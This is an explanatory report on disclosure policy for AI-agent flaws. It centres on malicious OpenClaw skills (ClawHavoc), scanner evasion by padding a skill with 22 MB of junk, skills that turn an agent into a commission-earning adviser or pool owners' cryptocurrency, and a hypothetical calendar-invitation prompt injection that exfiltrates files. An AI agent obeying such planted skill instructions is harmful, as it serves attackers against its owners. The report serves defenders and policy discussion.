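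Koi attributed 335 of the 341 skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, because the skills used almost identical methods. They posed as tools for cryptocurrency, YouTube or stock prices, and came with instructions for the owner to install something else first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners couldn't open. On a Mac, the owner had to paste in a terminal command that downloaded a program for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent that program for $500 to $1,000 a month.

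Other companies counted differently. On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported that the Google-owned malware-scanning service had detected hundreds of malicious skills within a few days. A week later, VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 skill packages, according to its *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages, Private Scanning + Livehunt Rules* (2026). The security company Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills it had analysed from the first weeks to be malicious.

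By 16 February, Koi's total had more than doubled to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to under 8%. These figures are also a poor guide to how many criminals were involved, since a single account had published more than 300 malicious skills, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Nor do they measure the number of victims, because some of the 341 skills may never have had a user.

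### Removal and scanning

Koi gave ClawHub its list of malicious skills for removal. That month OpenClaw also began scanning every skill with VirusTotal. According to The Hacker News (2026), the system computes a fingerprint of each skill and looks for it in VirusTotal's database. If it finds no match, it uploads the skill for analysis. An AI tool then examines what the skill does, and ClawHub approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it.

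Between February and May, Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two were published on 17 May and used the same trick as ClawHavoc, an instruction to paste a command from a website. ClawHub's automatic check had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

Another skill, omnicogg, got past the scanners because its instructions were padded with 22 MB of meaningless characters, and many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had publicly described it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. The remaining two skills exploited the agent's role as an adviser or a buyer. One recommended financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and loaded the list of products from the publisher's website each time. The other had agents pool their owners'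 cryptocurrency to promote a new token.

The financial adviser skill is difficult to catch at publication because its publisher could change the recommendations afterwards. Five cases are enough to establish that scanning missed some skills, but not to estimate the share it missed. Unit 42's company also sells protection against such skills, including Koi's product, so the sources of the two sets of findings share a commercial interest.

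OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. In June it added a scanner from NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that warnings from this scanner don't block a skill by themselves. A system called ClawScan weighs them with the other results and the publisher's history. OpenClaw says that recognising ordinary malware is largely a solved problem, but recognising skills that misuse an agent is not.

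Removing a skill from ClawHub doesn't delete it from computers where it's already installed. Owners who delete it themselves may still be at risk, because Unit 42 describes skills from the early campaigns that set up a scheduled task, which kept contacting the attackers' server after the skill was gone. Koi offers a tool that compares installed skills with its list, but owners won't think to run it until they hear about the problem.

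A disclosure window makes little sense here. The skill's author already knows what it does, so secrecy keeps the information only from owners. A researcher can reasonably give the marketplace a few hours to remove the skill and should then publish its name. The omnicogg case suggests that publication alone isn't enough, and that somebody also has to make sure the marketplace receives the report and acts on it.

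### Credentials that stay stolen

One of the skills Koi found, called rankaj, posed as a weather tool. It read the agent's configuration file, which included access keys, and sent the contents to an outside website. ClawHub can remove rankaj, and the agent's owner can delete it, but the thief still has the keys. They work until the owner cancels them at each service and creates new ones.

The same applies after an ordinary flaw. If an attacker stole an owner's access token through CVE-2026-25253, the owner needed to install the fix and then replace the token, because an attacker who can still use the flaw can steal the replacement too. For the same reason, an owner should remove any malware from a computer before changing passwords on it, or change them on a different computer.

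A disclosure window can help only before a theft. Once somebody has evidence that keys were stolen, each day of silence gives the thief more time to use them. Owners then need a warning and a list of what to replace, even if no fix exists. They can replace a stolen password, but they can't take back a leaked private email or a cryptocurrency payment.

### Where to report a failure that gets no CVE

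A CVE record has to name a product and a type or cause of mistake. That works well for the settings flaw in OpenClaw, but less well for an instruction that several agents obey because they use the same model. It also has no obvious place for an agent that gives away private emails even though its code contains no error.

Many AI companies offer no clear way to report AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no reporting channel and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. They chose the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, which are unlikely to include a hobbyist's new agent.

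Policies that did discuss AI often differed in what they accepted. The theft of a model through repeated questions was in scope in 90% of cases and prompt injection in 71%. Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, were in scope in only 27%, and false statements by the model in 17%. OpenClaw's refusal to accept prompt injection on its own is therefore stricter than most of these companies' stated policies, though some of them may also require proof of real damage.

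Piao and colleagues found that 46 of the companies explained which AI problems they wanted to hear about, 115 accepted reports but did not mention AI, and 103 rejected AI reports or had no channel for reports. A researcher who reports prompt injection to one of the 115 has to guess whether the company will treat it as a vulnerability.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass each report to everyone it affects. A CVE identifier doesn't provide that legal protection or, by itself, notify the other companies involved. In 2026, Longpre and other colleagues built a reporting tool along the lines of the 2025 proposal through their FLARE-AI project.

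FLARE-AI uses a much broader definition than the CVE Program. It defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if the policy is unwritten. Its reporting form has six required fields and shows further questions depending on the answers. The form produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Reporters can stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 existing systems in the survey allowed.

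The form is also meant to collect details that recipients often lack. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where the person was. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. The same model may behave safely in one agent product and dangerously in another that gives it access to a command line, so recipients can't tell from the name alone what to fix.

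CVE records, company reporting forms and incident databases are all in regular use. The AI Incident Database had collected 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. The FLARE-AI reporting form was an early demonstration when Longpre and colleagues described it, although several organisations had agreed to receive its reports. They developed it with CERT, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, so it is more likely to be adopted than a form that researchers designed alone.

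Suppose a student discovers that a calendar invitation can make Porter send out private files. If Porter's policy excludes prompt injection, the programmer may close the report without requesting a CVE number. With FLARE-AI, the student could send one report to both the programmer and the company behind the model. The programmer can restrict Porter's outgoing emails, and the company can train the model to resist similar invitations. Neither would have to act on the report, and the student would still have to decide when to warn Porter's owners.

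## What deadlines do researchers and laws now set?

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced within three days of each other that they would cut their disclosure deadlines from 90 days to as little as 30. Governments have set deadlines of a few days or hours, but in the European Union and the United States these apply to reporting flaws to the authorities and installing fixes, not to publishing flaws. China also restricts what researchers may publish. Most of these laws don't bind a hobbyist who gives an agent away.

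### Two new policies

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Time from report to publication | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | For reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| Extra time after a fix | None | 30 days before full details |
| If the maker doesn't answer | Same deadline | Outside coordinator after 15 days |
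| Flaw under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Exceptions | Five in 12 years | Flaws that makers can't fix quickly, for example in critical infrastructure |

Under its "Full X" rule, Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it to the maker, whether or not a fix has been released. It publishes earlier if the maker asks, and may do so if somebody else has already made the details public. Soon after each report, it also publicly names the maker and the product without describing the flaw.

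Silvanovich writes that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported last year, because attackers are more likely to find it too. Workload is another reason for the change, as the team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Under the old 90+30 rule, it often exchanged several messages with a maker just to agree on whether a fix was good enough. The new publication date depends only on the report date, so software can calculate it.

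Before choosing the dates, Project Zero consulted the makers it reports the most flaws to. They warned that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while makers were still learning to work faster. They also expected that a very short deadline would lead makers to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones reported by others, and that some makers might stop trying if they saw no chance of meeting it. Project Zero responded by spreading the cuts over almost 14 months.

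That schedule gives an established company time to hire people and improve its testing before 2028. It does little to help the maker of a viral agent, who may get the first serious report in the week the program becomes popular. The warning about makers giving up also seems more relevant to a volunteer, who can abandon the project, than to a company with customers.

Older policies assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic thinks neither assumption holds now, so it sets shorter deadlines. Faster fix-writing is a weaker reason to shorten deadlines for small projects, because writing the fix is only part of a volunteer's work. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure on maintainers and plans to include a fix or a stopgap with its reports where possible. It also plans to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them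 many findings.

If a maintainer doesn't answer the first report, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30. For a serious flaw, that leaves the coordinator 15 days to find someone who can fix it.

Anthropic also disclosed that some serious flaws were still secret more than 90 days after it reported them, past the deadline in its own policy. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. This leniency probably protected some users, but software makers who notice it may take the next deadline less seriously. The new deadlines also don't apply to flaws found by AI that no person has reviewed, such as those Anthropic's free scanner sends to maintainers.

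Neither policy has legal force, and each covers only flaws reported by the organisation that set it. A student who finds a flaw in Porter, the imaginary agent, can ignore both. But if Project Zero finds the flaw, the team will publish on its chosen date whether or not Porter's programmer agrees.

### Severity and time after a fix

Anthropic gives makers 15 more days to fix less serious flaws, while Project Zero sets the same deadline for every flaw. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

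The earlier model of harm supports the same deadline for flaws of any severity, at least when each flaw is considered alone. If each attack does twice as much damage, the expected harm doubles both from keeping the flaw secret and from publishing it without a fix, so the best publication date stays the same. But a maintainer with five reports and one free weekend has to decide which to fix first, and a shorter deadline for serious flaws encourages them to start with those. In practice the difference may be small, because Project Zero reports only flaws with a substantial effect on security.

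The policies differ more on how long owners have to update after a fix before the details come out. Suppose Porter's programmer releases the fix for a serious flaw on day 29. Under Project Zero's 2028 rule, the details come out on day 30, so owners have one day to update. Under Anthropic's rule, they have 30 days, until day 59. If the fix comes on day 5 instead, owners have 25 days under Project Zero's rule and still have 30 under Anthropic's.

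Silvanovich thinks the extra time is pointless because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately. Delay may even do harm by creating "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic has shortened its own waiting period from 45 days but has not dropped it.

The value of those 30 days depends on the flaw. Within a day, attackers built a working attack on Langflow from the advisory alone, so withholding a full account of that flaw would have protected few people. The OpenClaw attack had more steps and needed an owner to open a web page, so unskilled attackers might have waited for instructions. Anthropic's rule probably helps owners somewhat with flaws like this, if they update during the 30 days.

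### Is a flaw found with AI still a secret?

Some open-source maintainers doubt that flaws found with AI should have a disclosure window at all. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, raised the question in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 post to the public mailing list oss-security. Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to assume that if a researcher found a flaw with a language model, anyone else could easily find it too. An embargo, or agreed period of secrecy, would then serve little purpose.

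Stanley worried that someone else might ask the same model a similar question and get the same answer. Stanley also worried that companies that run language models might train them on users' conversations, and that a model could then reveal a secret flaw to a later user.

In a follow-up message, Stanley also described practical problems with secrecy. OpenStack's coordinators had so many private reports that they were accidentally revealing flaws before the fixes were ready. Developers were using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were supposed to be secret, and some resisted being told to stop. Many more people could help if the reports were public.

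Colleagues gave Stanley three reasons to keep the existing rules. Some business contracts forbid AI companies from training on customers' conversations. New information takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than OpenStack's 90-day limit. And searching with a language model is slow and expensive, so others could find the same flaw only in the sense that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money.

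The first two replies address leaks through training, but not someone else running the same search. The third does, but the cheap models in *HoF-Bench* found most of the flaws for $66. Searching a whole program would cost more, though probably not enough to deter a criminal who wants access to thousands of agents.

Willy Tarreau, a long-time maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), took a firmer position in the thread, writing, "Embargoes now play against security." Tarreau argued that attackers don't need the strongest model because a patient person can run a small one several times. Tarreau had started releasing fixes promptly and leaving unnecessary details out of the public description of each change.

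Jacob Bachmeyer suggested treating duplicate reports of a flaw as a signal to end the secrecy and speed up the fix. This would keep a flaw secret while only one person has reported it. But attackers don't report the flaws they find, so a lack of duplicates is weak evidence that nobody else knows.

ROI AI, a company that uses AI to find and report flaws, opposed publishing them. In its reply to the list, it argued that public reports put volunteers under time pressure and help attackers. It had sent about a dozen reports to OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. It later objected that OpenStack had made one of the company's serious reports public, and wrote that it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen.

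A dozen reports from one company are much weaker evidence about duplicates than the experience of maintainers who see every report. Bachmeyer also pointed out that many maintainers no longer answer invalid reports. But ROI AI's threat to withhold reports is a real objection to making them public, since a maintainer can't fix a flaw that nobody reports. Yet Tim Shephard, writing from the same company's address, had argued for shorter periods of exposure in a message that ROI AI (2026) later reproduced in *Sv*.

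### The Linux rule

The Linux kernel's maintainers received a particularly large number of duplicate reports. Their private security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Researchers were running similar tools on the same code, and nobody outside the list could see what others had already reported.

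Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed in May that people publicly report every flaw they find with ordinary AI tools. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that Torvalds was "only 99.9%" right. Up to three people had reported the same flaw within two days, Tarreau wrote, but someone might occasionally find a flaw through skill or luck that others could not easily match. Tarreau wanted an exception for such cases, though most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

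Joshua Peisach objected that a flaw can be known in theory while few people actually know about it. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, cited Dirty Frag, a flaw that became public without a fix or a CVE number and got its own website. With such publicity, many more people know where to look. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, supported making reports public after two months of duplicate reports, but wanted to keep complete working demonstrations private.

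The maintainers combined these positions. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says to treat a flaw found with AI as public, because several researchers often report such a flaw to the security team on the same day. The finder may mention publicly that a working demonstration exists but should send it only to maintainers who ask. People who are unsure whether a bug is a security problem should still report it privately. Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, noted on oss-security that maintainers of several programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree.

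The kernel's maintainers may hold back the fix for a secret flaw for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow testing and a coordinated release. That period starts when a good fix exists, not when somebody reports the flaw, and the maintainers set no limit on how long they may take to write the fix. If the flaw is already public, they release the fix immediately.

The model of harm gives a rough idea of when public reporting would help an agent like Porter. Suppose 100,000 people run Porter and its programmer needs 37 days to privately fix a flaw. If attackers have a 50% chance per month of finding the flaw, they do about 1.2 million copy-days of harm before the release. A public report that every attacker can use adds 100,000 copy-days of harm each day, so it is better only if it leads to a fix within 12 days. If attackers have a 10% chance per year, the fix would have to arrive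 within about five hours.

The result changes if attackers find flaws as quickly as the kernel's duplicate reports might suggest. If they had an even chance of finding a flaw within two days, keeping it secret for 37 days would cause 3.4 million copy-days of harm. A public report would then be better if the fix came within 34 days, only three days sooner than with a private report.

These estimates overstate the harm of public reports that follow Linux's practice, because the finder withholds the working demonstration and some owners may switch Porter off when they hear of the flaw. But thousands of kernel contributors can help with a public report, while Porter's programmer may get no extra help.

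### Europe's 24-hour reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the European market. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026.

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning this, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that the online platform for these reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was in operation.

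ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a flaw as exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's attack on a test copy therefore doesn't trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. Reports go to a national incident-response team and ENISA. The Act separately requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the flaw and any steps they can take, but it doesn't set a date for publishing the technical details.

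Whether a hobbyist has to obey the Act depends mainly on how they make money. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's July 2026 guidance on this question. The guidance isn't legally binding, but authorities will probably follow it.

Someone who gives away open-source software without a commercial purpose is outside the Act. A donation link doesn't change this, even if donations exceed the project's costs. Offering paid support doesn't by itself bring the free program under the Act. But the maker may become a manufacturer if donations work as a price for access, or if the free program exists to earn money from other products. Requiring users' personal data can also make the maker a manufacturer, unless the maker uses the data only to improve security or compatibility.

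For example, Porter's programmer can accept $500 a month in voluntary donations and still have no reporting duty. But if the programmer uses the free agent to sell a paid storage service, the Act might apply.

Under the Act, an individual who sells one version of a program has no duties for another version they give away, but a company or foundation in the same position has the lighter duties of an "open-source steward". ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes stewards' reporting duty as applying "once applicable", so it apparently did not begin in September with the manufacturers' duty. The new OpenClaw Foundation may eventually count as a steward, but Steinberger would probably have had no duty when he ran OpenClaw alone as a hobby.

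A company that sells a product built on Porter has the full duties of a manufacturer for that product, including choosing its open-source parts carefully. If attackers exploit a flaw in Porter's code, the company has 24 hours to warn the authorities, while the programmer who wrote the code has no deadline. The company would depend on a volunteer to fix the code unless it could do so itself.

### America's three-day limit

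In the United States, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. The directive sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with flaws in the software they use, so it limits the patch gap and not the disclosure window. CISA (2026) said it issued the directive partly because AI may leave defenders less time between a fix and the first attack.

CISA's deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine over the internet, whether the flaw is on its list of known exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain full or partial control. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives a range of 3 to 60 days. The least urgent flaws can wait until the next major upgrade.

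陳 (2026) explains the conditions for the three-day limit in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. The machine must be exposed to the internet, the flaw must be on CISA's list, and attackers must be able either to automate the attack or to gain full control. The three days include weekends. Under the previous rules, agencies usually had 14 to 21 days to fix a flaw on the list.

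An agency can also meet the deadline by switching the software off or disconnecting it from the internet, so the lack of a fix doesn't justify leaving the software exposed. For some urgent flaws, the agency must check whether attackers got in before the repair, a check that would be valuable for AI agents too.

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply fully with the directive. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, gave its suppliers the same deadline to adopt matching rules. Other contractors must follow the directive only if their contracts require it.

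CISA has already set very short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days left to comply with an order, although the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. Many organisations will struggle to meet such deadlines. Tenable, which sells software for managing flaws, cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

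The directive doesn't bind Porter's programmer or anyone who runs Porter at home. A federal agency that used Porter would have to act within the deadline, but it couldn't use the directive to make the programmer release a fix.

### China's reporting rule

China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, require a maker to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has attacked it. Under the European rule, the maker would have to report only after an attack.

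The Chinese rules also bind researchers, who generally can't publish a flaw before the maker has released a fix. The exception is when the researcher and the maker have jointly assessed the need to publish early and informed the authorities. Researchers also can't give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. Someone in China therefore couldn't simply follow Project Zero's rule and publish an unfixed flaw on day 30.

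China's rules give makers more time to prepare a fix without public pressure. They also give a government that conducts its own cyberattacks a collection of unfixed flaws, which critics outside China fear its intelligence services can use. Unlike the EU's rules, China's have no exemption for non-commercial open-source software, so a hobbyist in China who gives an agent away may have to report its flaws, while one in Austria would not.

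### Legal protection for researchers

A deadline is of little use if the finder is too afraid of prosecution to report the flaw. The legal risk depends partly on where the finder tests, because laws against computer intrusion mainly punish access to other people's systems without permission. Ethiack tested its own copy of OpenClaw, which carries much less legal risk than examining Moltbook's live database, as Wiz did.

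In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal computer-crime law for security research done in good faith. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or prosecutions under state law, and the department can change it.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) found that none of the ten bills protected researchers who use a powerful AI model in good faith, though none created an offence for researchers. The bills came from seven states, and four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io is a project that promotes legal safety for security researchers.

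The bills regulate large AI developers, not hobbyists; New York's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue. Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may make their models refuse more security questions, including those from people with permission to test a system. It presents this as an inference, and AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. If it is right, defenders would lose some help, while attackers could still use models that anyone can download.

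Connecticut's law has the most careful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access that damages data or a system and is either unauthorised or goes beyond what the owner has authorised. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, but an AI company can still refuse to help with such a test.

### The OpenClaw flaw under each policy

Ethiack reported CVE-2026-25253 on 26 January 2026, and the fixed Mac version came out on 30 January. The dates below show what would have happened if each rule had applied then.

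| Rule | Date for the OpenClaw flaw |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90 days | Details on 26 April |
| Project Zero, 60 days | Details on 27 March |
| Project Zero, 30 days | Details on 25 February |
| Anthropic, serious flaw | Details on 1 March, 30 days after the fix |
| Both, if the finder had seen attacks by 26 January | Details on 2 February |
| Linux, flaw found with AI | Public report on 26 January, without a working demonstration |
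| EU reporting duty | None for a non-commercial hobbyist |
| CISA's three-day limit | Not triggered without a listing by CISA |

The maintainers released the fix early enough to meet the deadline under every policy that sets one, so the choice between 30 and 90 days would have made no difference. Even the seven-day limit for flaws under attack would have expired three days after the release. depthfirst published its explanation on 1 February, before any of these deadlines, and Project Zero's policy would then also have allowed it to publish immediately.

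If a company selling a product built on OpenClaw had treated VulnCheck's doubtful listing of 19 February as reliable evidence of attacks on its own product, it would have had until 20 February to send the early warning required by the EU. But by then the fix had been available for three weeks.

Only the Linux rule would have let owners learn of the flaw before it was fixed. Under that rule, Ethiack would have reported the flaw publicly on 26 January because its AI tester had found it. People could have postponed installing OpenClaw, and the maintainers might have released the corrected version sooner. But attackers would have had three and a half days to look for the flaw before owners could repair it, and the description alone might have been enough for them to find it.

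The new deadlines would have mattered more for a slower project. Maintainers of the MCP servers described earlier took an average of 37 days to fix flaws that were already public. If they took as long after a private report, they would meet Project Zero's current 90-day deadline and the coming 60-day one, but under its 2028 deadline the details would come out a week before the fix. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for serious flaws would have the same effect from January 2027, although a fix supplied with the report might help the maintainers finish in time.

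## What rules would suit fast-spreading agents?

Disclosure rules for fast-spreading agents should depend on events as well as dates, because an agent can gain most of its users within one disclosure window. The rules should also protect people who never read an advisory. Six rules could help. Security teams already follow several of them separately, but none of the policies described so far combines all six. The proposal to apply them together to AI agents is an inference from the cases above.

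### Let events set the clock

The finder sets a fixed maximum wait before warning owners, say 30 days, and ends it early if the flaw is unlikely to stay secret. Three events would justify ending it early: signs of an attack, a public code change that reveals the flaw, and a report of the same flaw from a second finder. After any of these, the finder and the maintainer warn owners that day, even if they keep the technical details private for longer.

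Parts of this rule have been used or suggested before. In 2013 Google gave vendors seven days to fix or publicly acknowledge a flaw that attackers were already using, according to Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors To Reveal Or Fix*. Jacob Bachmeyer suggested ending secrecy when duplicate reports arrive. Ending it when a code change becomes public is an inference from the case of OpenClaw, whose corrected code was public for almost 32 hours before Mac owners could install it.

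A finder can learn a lot from a second report of the same flaw. Suppose the finder thinks the chance of someone else finding the flaw is equally likely to be 10% a year or 50% a month, the two rates in the earlier model of harm. The chance of a second report within a week is 0.2% at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one. If one arrives in that week, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises from 50% to 99%. If a month passes without one, that probability falls only to 34%. A second report is therefore a good reason to hurry, but the finder has little reason to relax just because a month passes without one. This calculation assumes that attackers find flaws as often as people who report them do, which nobody has measured.

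Landolt and colleagues describe a model by Canann that also supports the rule. The model predicts that disclosure makes users better off only if attackers can find new flaws so easily that they would attack anyway, and only if enough users install the fix. A duplicate report suggests that the first condition holds.

Silvanovich gives the best reason to prefer a fixed date: negotiating with makers is becoming "unmanageable" as reports multiply. But software can record when a second report arrives or a maintainer publishes a code change. Only evidence of an attack needs much judgement, and the doubtful listing of CVE-2026-25253 shows how hard such evidence can be to assess. Even Project Zero still makes exceptions for attacks and leaks.

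A shorter deadline can also lead to a rushed fix. An article on the security company LevelBlue's website accepted Google's seven-day rule for flaws that attackers were widely exploiting, but warned that pressure in less urgent cases could produce "a bad patch that will break your systems". The risk is smaller if the event brings forward only the warning. Owners can disconnect Porter, the imaginary agent, on the day of the warning while its programmer takes another two days to test the fix.

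### Send a tested fix with the report

A finder who can write code should send the maintainer a proposed fix, with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The maintainer can then start by reviewing a repair instead of writing one. Anthropic plans to do this where possible, and Steinberger asked OX for the same thing. Ethiack's proposed change helped OpenClaw correct its code in about two days.

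Lam (2026) describes a faster case. On the first day of a new job at the security company Calif, Lam installed the AI programming tool Claude Code and used it to look for flaws in radare2, an open-source tool for analysing programs. Lam found one at 11:24 and had a working attack 24 minutes later. The maintainers received the report at 14:48 and a proposed fix at 15:47. They accepted the fix at 17:00, a little over two hours after the report.

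Owners would still have had to wait for a release and install it. Radare2's maintainers also take security reports on a public page, so attackers could have read about the flaw that afternoon. Public reporting adds little risk if the repair takes two hours, but it would add much more for tool servers whose maintainers take an average of 37 days to fix a flaw.

Accepting code from strangers is risky because a fix can leave part of the flaw open or, if the stranger is dishonest, add a new way in. Some of the repairs to tool servers that Shi and colleagues examined left the flaw exploitable. The maintainer therefore has to check the fix, and a test covers only the attacks its author thought of. But a maintainer working alone would also have to check the repair, and the finder's test should usually make this faster.

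The fix should also stay private until the release, so the finder should not send it as a public pull request. Maintainers should not require a fix with the report, because a beginner who discovers that any website can control Porter has found something urgent, even if they can't repair it.

### Announce the flaw early and explain it later

An early notice tells people that a program has an unfixed flaw and how to reduce the risk, but not how the flaw works. Ranum proposed such warnings in 2000. Project Zero began testing a more limited version in July 2025 under the name Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the maker and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. It gives no advice on reducing the risk.

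Willis intended these notices mainly for companies that build other makers' code into their own products, so they could ask about a fix and prepare to adopt it. The maintainers of OpenClaw's more than 50 derivatives are in the same position.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 107 flaws reported in 2026 by 3 November. Makers had fixed 57 of them, in a median of 42 days. Another 44 were still within the deadline, and six had passed it without a fix. For 46 of the 57, the page lists the first user device known to have the fix as "Unknown". The trial therefore can't yet show whether early notices get fixes to users sooner, which was its main purpose.

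The maintainers of FreeType, an open-source library that draws text on screens, fixed four flaws in zero to four days. A notice published a week after the report would come too late to warn anyone about flaws like these. Early notices are more useful when the maker needs several weeks to fix a flaw.

Whether a notice helps attackers depends on what it reveals. Willis described it as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it contains nothing that would materially help anyone find the flaw. A commenter with the username structural on the discussion site Hacker News objected that a small, stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could affect security. An attacker who knows that one of them repairs a serious flaw can probably spot which one immediately. The maintainer can avoid this by publishing the corrected code only with the new version.

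AI tools may need very little information to find a flaw. In Calif's *MAD Bugs*, researchers told Claude that somebody had mentioned an unknown flaw in the text editor Vim that let an attacker run code when a user opened a file, and Claude found one. The researchers appear to have invented the rumour, so they would not have needed notice from anyone who had already found a flaw. Attackers can invent similar rumours about any program.

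But the prompt was more specific than Project Zero's notices, because it described both the damage and the action that triggered it. Useful advice to owners can reveal the same things. "Do not open Porter's settings page" protects owners who want to keep using the agent, but it also shows attackers where to look. "Switch Porter off until Friday" reveals much less, though fewer owners will do it.

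The model of harm can be used to estimate how many owners would have to act on an early notice to offset the risk it adds. Suppose 100,000 people run Porter, the fix takes 37 days, and attackers have a 50% chance per month of finding the flaw. The harm before the release is then about 1.2 million copy-days. If a notice on day 3 doubles the daily rate at which attackers find the flaw and no owners protect themselves, the harm rises to 1.8 million copy-days. A third of owners would have to protect themselves immediately to bring the harm back to its original level. If the notice raises the attackers' rate by only a tenth, 6% of owners would be enough.

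A program's growth is a better reason to publish early. If Porter grows by the same percentage each day, from 1,000 copies to 100,000 over those 37 days, it has fewer than 1,500 copies on day 3. Almost everyone the flaw could harm has yet to install Porter. They can protect themselves by waiting to install it, which is much easier than finding and switching off a program they already depend on. The notice should therefore appear on the download page and in the installation instructions, where newcomers will see it.

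### Warn those who can shield users

Some companies can block attacks on software that its owners have not updated. Giving them the details shortly before publication lets them start blocking attacks before most attackers learn of the flaw. The React2Shell flaw of December 2025 is a good test of this rule because it was easy to exploit, affected a great many websites, and became public only after several companies had prepared.

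React is an open-source library for building web pages, which Meta created. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in, by sending it one malicious request. It had the maximum severity score of 10. According to *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025), Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November, and Meta confirmed it the next day. On 1 December the React team had a fix and began working with hosting companies. It published the fix and announced the flaw on 3 December.

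Hosting companies therefore had about two days' notice. Some may have had more, because CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that Vercel, which develops the affected web framework Next.js, started coordinating with cloud providers within hours of Davidson's report. According to Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025), the company, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking the attack on 2 December. It first gave the filter a general description and added the flaw's name only after the announcement.

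Attackers acted quickly. On the evening of 4 December, Amazon's security chief said several groups linked to the Chinese state were exploiting the flaw, according to The Record. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) dates the first genuine public exploit to about 30 hours after the announcement. CISA added the flaw to its known-exploited list on 5 December.

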